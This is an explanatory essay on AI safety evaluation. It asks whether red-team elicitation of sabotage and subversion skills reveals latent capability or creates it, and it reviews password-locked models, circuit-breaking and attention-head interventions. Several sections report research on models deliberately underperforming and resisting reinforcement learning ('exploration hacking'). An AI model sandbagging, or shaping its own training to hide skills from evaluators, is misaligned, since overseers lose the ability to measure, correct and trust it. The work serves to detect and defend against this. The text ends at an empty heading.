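# Whether red-team elicitation creates new subversion capability or reveals latent capability

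## What do red teams do to a model before they measure it?

In AI safety, elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can, so that a test measures its full capability. A red team is a group of people or models that plays the adversary in such a test. Some red teams test for subversion, in which a model acts against its overseers' intentions while avoiding detection. In a sabotage evaluation, for example, the red team tells the model to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work, then counts how often it succeeds without anyone noticing.

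Before measuring a model, a red team usually helps it do the task. The team may give the model tools, a private place to reason, a ready-made plan, or training aimed at success. People disagree about what a high score then means. The help may have brought out a latent capability, which is a skill the model had but did not show under ordinary prompting, or it may have taught the model knowledge or skill it lacked.

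### The model and its surroundings

A language model is a program that turns text into more text. Its output depends on the prompt, which is the text that a user or another program gives it, and on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, even when different prompts produce much better or worse answers.

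Developers can change the weights later by training the model further. Fine-tuning trains it on additional data, often worked examples of the task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the trainer rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The trainer needs a way to score solutions but doesn't need one to show the model.

A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated calls or a fixed procedure to follow. It does not change the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator app for a model that has to do mathematics. Memory has to come from the scaffold because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone puts back into the prompt.

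A scratchpad is space where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each written step becomes input for the steps that follow. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A system that responded immediately answered "a sugar cube". A system that wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean. Because these were two different systems, the example shows what a scratchpad does but is weak evidence of how much it helps.

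A monitor is a person or a second model that inspects what the first model writes and does, and flags anything suspicious. A hidden scratchpad is one that the monitor cannot read.

### Why evaluators help at all

An evaluator learns more when a model passes a test than when it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes success on a task as a lower bound on what a system can do. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also result from a clumsy prompt or a bug that cut off half the instructions.

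Safety decisions often rely on a model's failure to do something dangerous in testing. A developer who wants to release the model would like to conclude that it cannot do the dangerous thing, which requires an upper estimate of its capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. For the bound to hold, the red team must be at least as dangerous as whatever it stands in for, which might be a human adversary who adapts the model to a bad purpose, or the model itself behaving as badly as it can in deployment.

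METR (2024), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for not testing a model exactly as it comes:

- Someone who steals or downloads the weights, or who works at the laboratory, can fine-tune the model or otherwise improve it.
- If many people use the model, some of them will try a great many prompts, and it is hard to put a ceiling on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.
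- The developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular test tasks while keeping most of the relevant abilities.

In an experiment from the same month, METR (2024) tested how much further training and better tooling raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a fault on a server, building a simple website or answering science questions with web access. The model straight from its first stage of training, in a simple scaffold, succeeded about 5% of the time. A version that OpenAI had trained further reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the agent generate eight candidate actions at every step and take the one that a separately trained scoring model rated highest. This raised success to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

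So most of the change in score came from changes to the weights. But METR had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, and thought more effort would probably have narrowed the gap. The models are also several generations old. And the experiment didn't establish why the score changed. OpenAI's training may have taught GPT-4 things about servers, or it may mostly have got the model to follow instructions and use what it had already learned.

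*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. It cites research that likens the gains from elicitation to those from multiplying training compute by between five and twenty. The institute wants to avoid underestimating models, so for its purpose it can treat unlocking an ability and enhancing it together. Most of the dispute over whether elicitation reveals capability or creates it is about the difference between the two.

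Elicitation is now an expected part of testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will ordinarily use the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which commits the developer to either fine-tuning a model on the capability under test or prompting and scaffolding the model to enhance that capability. As these two sources present them, neither rule requires the evaluator to separate the model's contribution to the result from that of the elicitation.

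A score reported without the elicitation method is therefore hard to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration if it omits how testers elicited the performance.

### Four kinds of help

Red teams help a model in four main ways before they measure it. They can give it room to reason, usually in a scratchpad, which may be hidden. They can give it tools and memory through a scaffold. They can supply a plan, so that the model doesn't have to devise its own strategy. They can also optimize for success by training the model, or searching through many prompts, to raise its score on the task they are about to measure.

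*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model, partly by what each one changes. By that measure, writing a better prompt and retrieving documents for the model belong in the same group because both add to its context, while fine-tuning changes its weights. Evaluators studying subversion also need to ask how much computing the model uses for each answer and what the monitor can see.

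| Help | Weights | Input | Computing per answer | What the monitor can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room to reason | Same | Grows by the model's own notes | More | Only the answer and actions, if the scratchpad is hidden |
| Tools and memory | Same | Gains tool results and saved notes | More, some of it outside the model | Tool use, if the monitor has the logs |
| Supplied plan | Same | Gains the red team's strategy | Roughly the same | The actions, but not the plan unless the red team shares it |
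| Optimization for success | Different after training, same after a prompt search | Different after a prompt search | Roughly the same in the test, a lot beforehand | The resulting behavior, but not the optimization |

The column on weights doesn't settle the whole question, but some evidence suggests that changing a model's weights can give it new skill, while leaving them unchanged draws on skill it already has. *SIA* (2026) describes an AI agent that improves by revising its scaffold and updating its weights, and applies it to harmless tasks, including writing fast code for a particular computer chip. After training, the model used design patterns suited to that chip which the original model never produced, however good the scaffold. The paper concludes that the scaffold shapes how the agent searches, while training changes what the model knows.

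Still, "never produced" covers only the scaffolds that people tried. The rule also fails in the other direction. A supplied plan leaves the weights unchanged but can contain the very idea that the model couldn't come up with. Training can change the weights and only stop a model from giving up early.

### One chess puzzle, solved four ways

Suppose someone gives a language model a chess puzzle in which White can force checkmate in three moves, and the model answers immediately and gets it wrong. The person then tries several kinds of help, one at a time and starting afresh each time, and the model succeeds with each. Was the model able to solve the puzzle all along?

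With a notepad, the model writes down some candidate moves, works through Black's replies and finds the mate. Nobody told it anything about chess. Every line on the notepad came from the same weights that had produced the wrong answer, so it seems natural to say that the model already had the ability and only lacked space to work. A skeptic can reply that plenty of people can multiply six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and that the original question was whether the model could find the mate without a notepad. Who is right depends on which conditions we assume when we say the model "could" find the mate, and so on what it means to have a capability.

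When the model has a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, it sends the engine the position and copies out the reply. The engine finds the mate, so the model has shown that it can describe a position correctly and use a tool, but not that it can solve chess puzzles by itself. But if the model will have an engine wherever people use it, an opponent will face the two together, and together they can solve the puzzle.

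Next, the helper tells the model the first move. In many puzzles, finding that move is the only hard part. It might be a queen sacrifice that looks absurd but forces Black's replies, making the rest easy. A model that finishes such a puzzle has shown that it can carry out an idea, but not that it can find one. It gets more credit if Black has several defenses and the model answers each correctly.

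METR's guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures, which evaluators should fix, from "real" ones, which should count against the model if a good-faith effort does not remove them. A failure is spurious if the model lacks a generally useful fact, such as how its tools work, that could be added to every prompt, but real if the model lacks a hint that applies only to a particular task. An evaluator may therefore tell the model to look at checks and captures first in every chess puzzle, but telling it that a particular puzzle starts with a queen sacrifice does part of the puzzle for it. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

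Training on similar puzzles is the hardest case to judge. If the model then solves the puzzle, it may have learned the mating pattern from the examples, or it may already have been able to calculate well enough and only needed to get used to the notation or to checking an answer before giving it. Redwood Research points out that a model trained directly on a task may just learn the task, and that even GPT-2, a small, early language model, could probably learn a simple form of conditional misbehavior this way. If the training set included this exact puzzle, the model may only have remembered the solution, which is why METR tells evaluators to keep solutions to the test tasks out of the training data.

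In a sabotage evaluation, the red team gives the model a hidden scratchpad (the notepad), a scaffold with tools (the engine), a plan (the first move), and training against the monitor (the practice puzzles). An evaluator can misread the resulting score in two ways.

If experienced security engineers on the red team write a clever strategy, the model follows it step by step, and the monitor misses it, the score measures the engineers' skill at least as much as the model's. It would be a mistake to report that score as the model's own ability to deceive its overseers.

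The other error is to attribute a model's real skill to the red team. For example, a model fails a task, then succeeds when given a scratchpad, and the evaluator credits the scratchpad even though the model wrote all the reasoning. Two careful people can look at the same run and accuse each other of these two errors. Which error is worse depends on how much of the red team's help the model will have in deployment.

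## When does a model count as already having a capability?

To decide whether help has revealed a skill or supplied it, an evaluator needs to know what it takes for a model to have a skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give three definitions, which they call informal because they knew of no rigorous ones:

- A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task.
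- It possesses a capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability itself.
- A capability is hidden from someone who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out, although such a prompt exists.

Their example is translating single words from French to English. It is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because then the model only has to look the words up.

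The capabilities a model exhibits can depend on small details. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Under the definitions, these models still had the capability to give those users better answers but did not exhibit it. It would be odd to conclude that the models had less knowledge whenever they were talking to such a user.

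The definitions don't specify how often a model has to succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a problem within a given computing budget. Success is effectively impossible below the first, which is tiny, and reliable above the second, which is much higher. In between, the model sometimes gets the right answer, perhaps by luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failure may come from random variation in the output, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

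The right success-rate threshold also depends on how much harm one success could do. One success in fifty attempts would be too low a rate to be useful in translation, but it could be a serious problem in a model trying to evade its monitor.

### Where a hint becomes the answer

The translator prompt and the dictionary are easy cases. In harder cases between the two, an evaluator could add a few sample translations, a warning about French words that look like English words but mean something else, or a list of the hundred most common French words with their meanings.

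The evaluator can find out what the list did by scoring the listed and unlisted words separately. If scores improve only on the listed words, the list supplied the answers. If they improve on the unlisted words too, the model must have got those meanings from somewhere else, and the list probably just made the task clearer.

This works because knowing one word is largely independent of knowing another. The parts of a plan for evading a monitor are less independent. One good idea in the plan may improve every attempt, including those at tasks the red team never considered, and the red team would still deserve credit for the idea.

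The answer also depends on how the evaluator describes the task. A model that translates a word using a dictionary has shown that it can look words up, but the dictionary supplied most of what translation requires. Similarly, when the evaluator supplies a plan, as with the first move in the chess puzzle, success is evidence that the model can carry out a deception, but not that it can devise one. An evaluator who reports only that the model "can sabotage" has not distinguished between these two abilities.

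So the definition of possession depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate but don't define further. Their experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because they knew which skills they had deliberately hidden in the models. An evaluator with an ordinary model doesn't have that knowledge.

### Why failed prompts can't show that a skill is missing

An evaluator needs only one reasonable prompt that works to show that a model has a capability, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that the model lacks it.

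There are a great many possible prompts. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>10</sup> prompts of just ten tokens, or about 10<sup>47</sup>. Almost all are gibberish, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance which of the sensible ones will work. Greenblatt and colleagues note that people regularly discover new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse, so the known techniques give only a lower bound on what prompting can elicit.

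If a model had a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt with a given prompt, it would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. So after 300 straight failures, an evaluator can be fairly confident that the success rate with that prompt is below 1%. The success rate could still be higher with a prompt that nobody has tried.

If skilled people try a wide range of prompts and none reveals a skill, that is some evidence that the model lacks it, provided similar searches have usually found the skills that were there. Sometimes we have a stronger reason to think so. For example, no prompt will get a model to report a random number generated after its training ended, except by luck, because the model never had access to the number. That kind of argument is hard to make about subversion, which draws on ordinary abilities such as planning, programming and guessing what a reader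 will notice.

### Skills that a little training would bring out

By the definition above, a model that fails under every reasonable prompt but succeeds after a small amount of fine-tuning did not have the capability beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this. Their definition covers capabilities that people could misuse through the developer's interface and capabilities that a model pursuing unintended aims could exploit itself. It excludes capabilities that someone with the weights, or with permission to fine-tune the model, could easily obtain.

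Widening the definition to include any skill that "reasonable" training would bring out would bring back the dictionary problem in a worse form. Someone could train the model on the dictionary until it had memorized every entry. That would move the dictionary from the prompt into the weights, where it would be much harder to notice. We can read a prompt to see what it gives away, but we usually can't tell from a change in the weights whether training stored new French vocabulary or made the model use vocabulary it already had.

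In earlier work on safety training, a little fine-tuning brought back behavior that developers had trained models to avoid. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear whether such fine-tuning elicits a hidden capability or reintroduces a lost one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a similar imaginary case, in which a dead electrical wire is attached to a gadget that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Testing the wire with a conductor will show a current, even though the wire was dead until the test. The philosopher David Lewis proposed asking instead what the wire would do if it kept its present internal properties during the test. A definition of capability based on prompts applies the same condition to models, because it covers only what a model can do with its weights unchanged.

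Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, likewise treat the models before and after fine-tuning as two different models. The fine-tuned model's success is direct evidence only about that model. But they think it can also be indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning used very little computing compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computing needed might measure how difficult the capability is to elicit.

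### Would the model succeed if it tried?

A traditional proposal in philosophy is that a person has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the conditional analysis. It allows for people who can do something but choose not to. It also looks useful for AI, since a model may give a poor answer because it is doing a different task from the one the evaluator intended.

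Harding and Sharadin adapt the proposal to models. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a choice of prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

They also propose a test. Suppose the model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. The evaluator changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", which shouldn't. If the model responds correctly to both changes, it is probably adding. If the original prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question, it would still answer 57 after the first change, and the evaluator could see that it had never been adding.

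The evaluator can apply the same idea to the dictionary by changing the entry for *chien* to "teapot". If the model still answers "dog", it already knows some French, whereas if it answers "teapot", it is using the dictionary, though it may also know the right word and be following the dictionary anyway. Harding and Sharadin warn that the test is difficult to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input may be relevant to the task.

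The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. In one, which the encyclopedia takes from Keith Lehrer, a person is so averse to red candy that they can't choose to take a piece. They would take one if they chose to, but because they can't make that choice, it seems wrong to say that they are able to take one.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case for AI, in which safety training works so well that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still produce hate speech if it tried, but they think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. One fix is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, this means having a decent probability of producing the relevant text.

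They don't think actual safety training is that thorough. In their view, training a model on people's preferences usually changes how often it tries to do harmful things but leaves its underlying capabilities mostly intact. They point out that such training is a small adjustment compared with the training before it, and that further fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt can easily get around it. If this is right, a jailbreak mostly reveals capabilities the model already had. But the argument concerns behavior that safety training has suppressed, so it doesn't settle whether a model had a skill that it never showed even before safety training.

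Other examples in this literature correspond to different ways in which a test can mislead:

- *The missed putt.* A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She was still able to make it, so trying and failing once doesn't show inability.
- *The tennis player without a racket.* A trained player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she can't do it where she is. Giving her a racket restores the opportunity without making her any better at tennis.
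- *The packed glass.* A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck. The packing masks its fragility without removing it. Harding and Sharadin say the same about a perfect filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs. The model keeps its general ability but can't exercise it in that deployment.
- *The Styrofoam dish.* When someone strikes the dish, it makes a sound that enrages a nearby hater of Styrofoam, who tears it apart. The dish breaks after being struck, but it wasn't disposed to break that way. Something else did the breaking.

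Defenders of the "revealing" view tend to treat a scaffold as a tool that lets the model use an ability it already has, as a racket does for a tennis player. Their opponents suspect that the red team produces the result while the model gets the credit. I don't think either view fits every kind of help. A file viewer is a lot like a racket, whereas giving the model a detailed plan to follow mechanically is closer to producing the result for it.

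Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence (what someone knows how to do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa et al., 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and speaks the other only when the situation calls for it.

They trained a small image-generating model on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether it could produce small blue circles, which it had never seen. At some point during training, they could get it to produce the right picture by adjusting its internal activity directly, but an ordinary prompt didn't work until substantially later.

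This case is difficult for a definition based on prompts, because the skill seems to be in the network before ordinary prompting can elicit it. Park and colleagues suspect that larger models also acquire skills this way, but their main experiments used tiny pictures of simple shapes. As with the dictionary, we can also ask how much of the answer an internal adjustment supplied.

### Which system are we talking about?

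Some philosophers say the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. This distinction leaves less to argue about.

The encyclopedia's article on abilities distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. A similar distinction applies to models. Two copies of the same weights have the same narrow abilities, but if one has a scratchpad and tools, its wide abilities may be much greater.

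Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture and count everything else as background conditions. But they regard this as largely a matter of convention. If a piece of software stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. They also think a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model.

Suppose a model fails two puzzles when it has to answer at once. It solves puzzle A when someone gives it a scratchpad. It solves puzzle B only when someone also tells it the key idea. Whether each success is new or latent depends on the system we had in mind:

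| System | Solving puzzle A | Solving puzzle B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, answering at once | New | New |
| Weights with a scratchpad | Latent | New |
| Weights with a scratchpad, scaffold and supplied plan | Latent | Latent |

A capability is "latent" here if the system could already solve the puzzle, even if nobody had yet asked it to. The bottom row shows why we can't just call a capability latent without saying what the system includes. If we count the red team's plan as part of the system, then of course the system could already solve puzzle B.

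So people who disagree about whether a scratchpad created a skill may be talking about different systems. Which system to consider depends on the question. Someone asking what a training run put into the weights should keep the surroundings fixed, while someone asking what a product could do should include the tools that come with it. A red team's plan belongs in the system only if the model will have that plan, or could produce or find an equally good one.

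### How much did someone have to supply?

Even after naming the system, we may not want a simple yes or no, because capabilities seem to come in degrees. The encyclopedia's article on dispositions notes that we compare how fragile things are, and that the simple conditional analysis has no room for degrees. A model that needs a one-line reminder is usually closer to having a skill than one that needs full instructions, unless the one line gives away the hard part, like the queen sacrifice in the chess puzzle.

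An evaluator can measure part of this by supplying the answer to one step at a time. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models that handle images and video as well as text. It broke ten tasks into 46 smaller ones. For each step that a later step depended on, the model was given the correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

In one example, supplying the answer to a single step raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%. To see how much of the original failure this removed, they divide the improvement by the original failure rate:

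(0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52

Supplying one answer recovered about half of the failures. Across the tasks classed as cognitive, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72% when the models received correct answers to all the earlier steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three quarters of the errors remained. The models could often do the last step of a cognitive task but couldn't get to it unaided, so it would be misleading to say either that they could do the whole task or that they lacked the reasoning it called for.

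In ten of the twelve models, wrong answers to the earlier steps improved performance on cognitive tasks compared with no help. Some of the benefit of help may therefore come from how it organizes the problem, even when its content is wrong. A red team could check for this by comparing its plan with an equally well organized plan that contains poor ideas. If both raise the score by the same amount, the good ideas probably weren't responsible for the improvement.

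Another check is to give the same help to a weaker model. Suppose a plan raises a strong model's success rate from 10% to 80%. If the same plan raises a weaker model's rate from 10% to 75%, the plan supplies nearly all of the capability. If the weaker model only reaches 15%, the strong model must have contributed something that the weaker one lacked.

Hu and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they gave models the correct answers to individual steps. With the same help, the four best models completed more of the tasks they had previously failed than the other models did.

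The comparison has limits whether the weaker model fails or succeeds. If it fails, it may have lacked the skill under test, or it may have lost track of a long prompt or misused a tool. Ideally, the weaker model would follow instructions as well as the strong one and lack only the skill in question, but such a model may be hard to find. If the weaker model succeeds, the help was enough for the task, but the strong model may still have had the skill already. A fluent French speaker and a beginner can both translate a word with a dictionary. To tell them apart, we have to give each of them a fair chance to answer without it.

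## Can elicitation recover a skill known to be in the model?

To check whether elicitation finds the skills a model has, researchers plant a harmless skill in a model, train the model to hide it, and then try to recover it. If they can't, they know elicitation missed a skill the model had.

### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced a widely used way of doing this in 2024. A password-locked model shows a skill only when a particular password is in the prompt. To make one, they took a strong model and a weak model and collected answers from both to the same kind of problem. They then fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on two sets of examples. For each problem *x*, the training data paired

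- *x* with the weak model's answer, and
- password + *x* + password with the strong model's answer.

The finished model solves problems well when the prompt contains the password and imitates the weak model otherwise. Most of the prompts that called for a weak answer contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one rather than just react to extra text.

For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with about seven billion weights, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, with about one billion. Anyone with the password can confirm that the model still has the skill after locking, but the people trying to elicit the skill have to work without the password.

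There were five tasks:

- writing programs (3,837 problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve)
- solving mathematics problems that call for written reasoning (12,500 problems)
- explaining what is wrong with a piece of code (3,726 problems)
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects (15,439 questions)
- applying a series of made-up functions to four digits, a toy task simple enough for the researchers to train small models on it from scratch

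### One good example can be enough

To elicit the hidden skills, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password, and tested them on new problems. On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples.

The difference probably comes from how much information each example contains. A long program shows at every step what sort of answer the trainer wants, while the correct letter in a four-option question carries at most two bits, and the model can memorize it.

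It is hard to see how one program could teach a model to solve hundreds of unrelated programming problems, so training on it must mostly have changed which of its existing skills the model used. The researchers can check that explanation here because the password brings out the same skills without any training.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker, error-prone model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many examples they saw. According to the paper, a real safety test may therefore underestimate a model if it relies on examples from an older one, as Anthropic's did when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous capabilities.

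Even training on correct explanations of faulty code didn't fully restore the scores the models reached with the password. The password-locked skill had come partly from reinforcement learning, and the correct explanations may have been in a style the model couldn't imitate well. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed the gap.

As a check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model, the kind of answers the locked models already gave. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. These answers contained nothing new for the models to learn, so the extra training must have disturbed the lock itself. The researchers treat the effect as a nuisance, but it shows that a score can rise after training for reasons unrelated to the content of the examples.

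### Unlocking spreads to other skills

Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and examples at one level of difficulty restored it at other levels. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, and found that examples of one helped unlock the other. On the multiple-choice test, how far the effect spread depended on the subject.

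Unlocking one subject spread to others even when each subject had its own password. Those locks worked less well to begin with, though, since the models performed better than intended without the password and worse than intended with it.

This spread is further evidence that the training revealed skill the model already had. Solutions to programming exercises contain almost nothing about geometry, so if training on them restores a model's geometry, the most likely reason is that the model had learned a general habit of answering badly and the training broke it. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to lock only one subject because the idea of giving correct answers in general is more prominent in the model than the idea of giving correct answers in biology.

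Results from the toy task partly support the objection that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, so a lock made by fine-tuning should be easy to remove. Small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to reach the same level as models that had learned the skill first and been locked later, though they still needed few overall. A skill that a model has never shown openly may therefore take more effort to bring out than these experiments suggest.

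### Locks that hold against prompting

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a password lock tougher by adding circuit-breaking. An ordinary password lock trains the model only on what to write. Circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to be different when the password is missing.

They then compared three ways of getting past the locks: prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, in which the evaluator adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill under both kinds of lock, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever the evaluator can do it.

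Later work makes that advice look less certain when good examples are scarce. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the same two kinds of lock on versions of a Mistral model. The "base" version has had only the first stage of training, while the "instruct" version was also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each attempt at elicitation.

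| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it (prefilling) | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved questions in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
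| Training only selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

In prefilling, the evaluator writes the opening words of the answer so that the natural continuation is the correct option. This takes almost no resources. It worked much better than full fine-tuning on the ordinary password locks, but worse on the circuit-broken instruct model.

Fine-tuning also gave erratic results. On the password-locked base model, full fine-tuning averaged 28% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The paper's main comparisons used only four training examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

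Because results vary down each column, an evaluator who tried only noise, or only five solved questions, on an unfamiliar model could conclude that it lacked a skill that another method could bring out.

### Reinforcement learning needs some success to reward

Often nobody can write good examples, but somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Reinforcement learning suits that situation.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several simple versions. In one, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this process 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever found a correct solution.

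Some arithmetic shows why the starting point matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a batch of *n* attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a success rate of 5%, about a third of batches of eight attempts contain at least one correct answer to reward, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at 0.1%. If every attempt in a batch fails, a trainer who scores answers only as right or wrong gives them all the same score, and the model learns almost nothing from them.

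A model that avoided succeeding could therefore leave the training with nothing to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this in *Exploration Hacking*. They use the term for a model deliberately changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. They trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers, to underperform on certain tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to reward success on those tasks.

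Some of the models did not recover easily. On a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, a model that had only been told in its prompt to underperform returned to its normal performance within 100 training steps, but a model trained to underperform was still well below that level after more than 500.

On a general programming test, the unlocked model's code passed about 65% of the checks. The locked model did equally well in ordinary contexts but passed only about 20% in contexts where it had learned to hold back. Reinforcement learning restored much of the skill in lightly locked versions but comparatively little in heavily locked ones. During training that rewarded correct answers to biology questions, one locked model got worse in the context where it had learned to hold back, even as it improved elsewhere.

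The same training improved models without a lock, so the method was working. The locked models also still had the skill. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the locked programming models on good solutions from a smaller model in the same family (about four billion weights), performance returned to normal within about 100 steps, even for the heavily locked versions. On the biology questions, recovery took ten steps.

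If a model doesn't improve under reinforcement learning, that is poor evidence that it lacks the skill. The evidence is better if the evaluator has also tried fine-tuning on good examples without success. Scoring answers in finer detail also strengthens the evidence, because it is harder for a model to hold back when different degrees of partial success earn different rewards.

These models resisted because the researchers trained them to. Jang and colleagues also tested several leading models without this training. Given enough information about their situation, some reasoned about holding back to influence their training, but they rarely did so when told only that they were in training. The resistance experiments used one model family and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. A different algorithm or a longer run might have overcome the resistance.

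### Recovering a skill by switching parts off

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about what the examples added to the model. Niyigaba and colleagues avoid most of that doubt by removing something from the model.

The researchers gave a model the same 400 multiple-choice questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and the other giving it a reason to answer wrongly, without changing its weights. They recorded the activity of every attention head, a component that lets the model use earlier parts of a text when it processes a later part. They then linked heads whose activity rose and fell together, and sorted the heads into groups with many links among their members.

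When a model underperformed, heads had fewer links within their own groups, across all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. These links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points as a share of all the links a head could have. Rewording the honest prompt changed that share by at most 0.24 points.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, but only at the last token before the answer. In one test, this raised the accuracy of an underperforming Qwen3-32B from about 27% to 65%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 27%. On more than 13,000 questions, an underperforming Mistral model gained 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between heads. Switching off random heads lowered its score by about one point. Under the honest prompt, the procedure lowered accuracy by no more than 1.25 points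 in any of the four models.

Silencing a component gives the model no worked examples or facts. Choosing which components to silence does require information, but that information came from the model's own activity on other questions. A rise of almost forty points is therefore very difficult to explain as the result of teaching.

The models' low scores already suggested that they knew many of the answers. When told to underperform, Llama-3.3-70B got only 6.5% of grade-school science questions right. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% on these four-option questions whatever strategy it followed, so scoring that far below chance requires knowing many of the correct answers and avoiding them.

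The last row of the earlier table comes from an extension of this method that also trains the selected heads on a few correct answers, so it loses some of the advantage of pure removal. The method also depends on finding some condition in which the model performs better, so an evaluator couldn't use it on a model that fails under every condition. With the password-locked models, the researchers couldn't use the password, so they used prefilled answers instead.

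### What happens to models that aren't hiding anything

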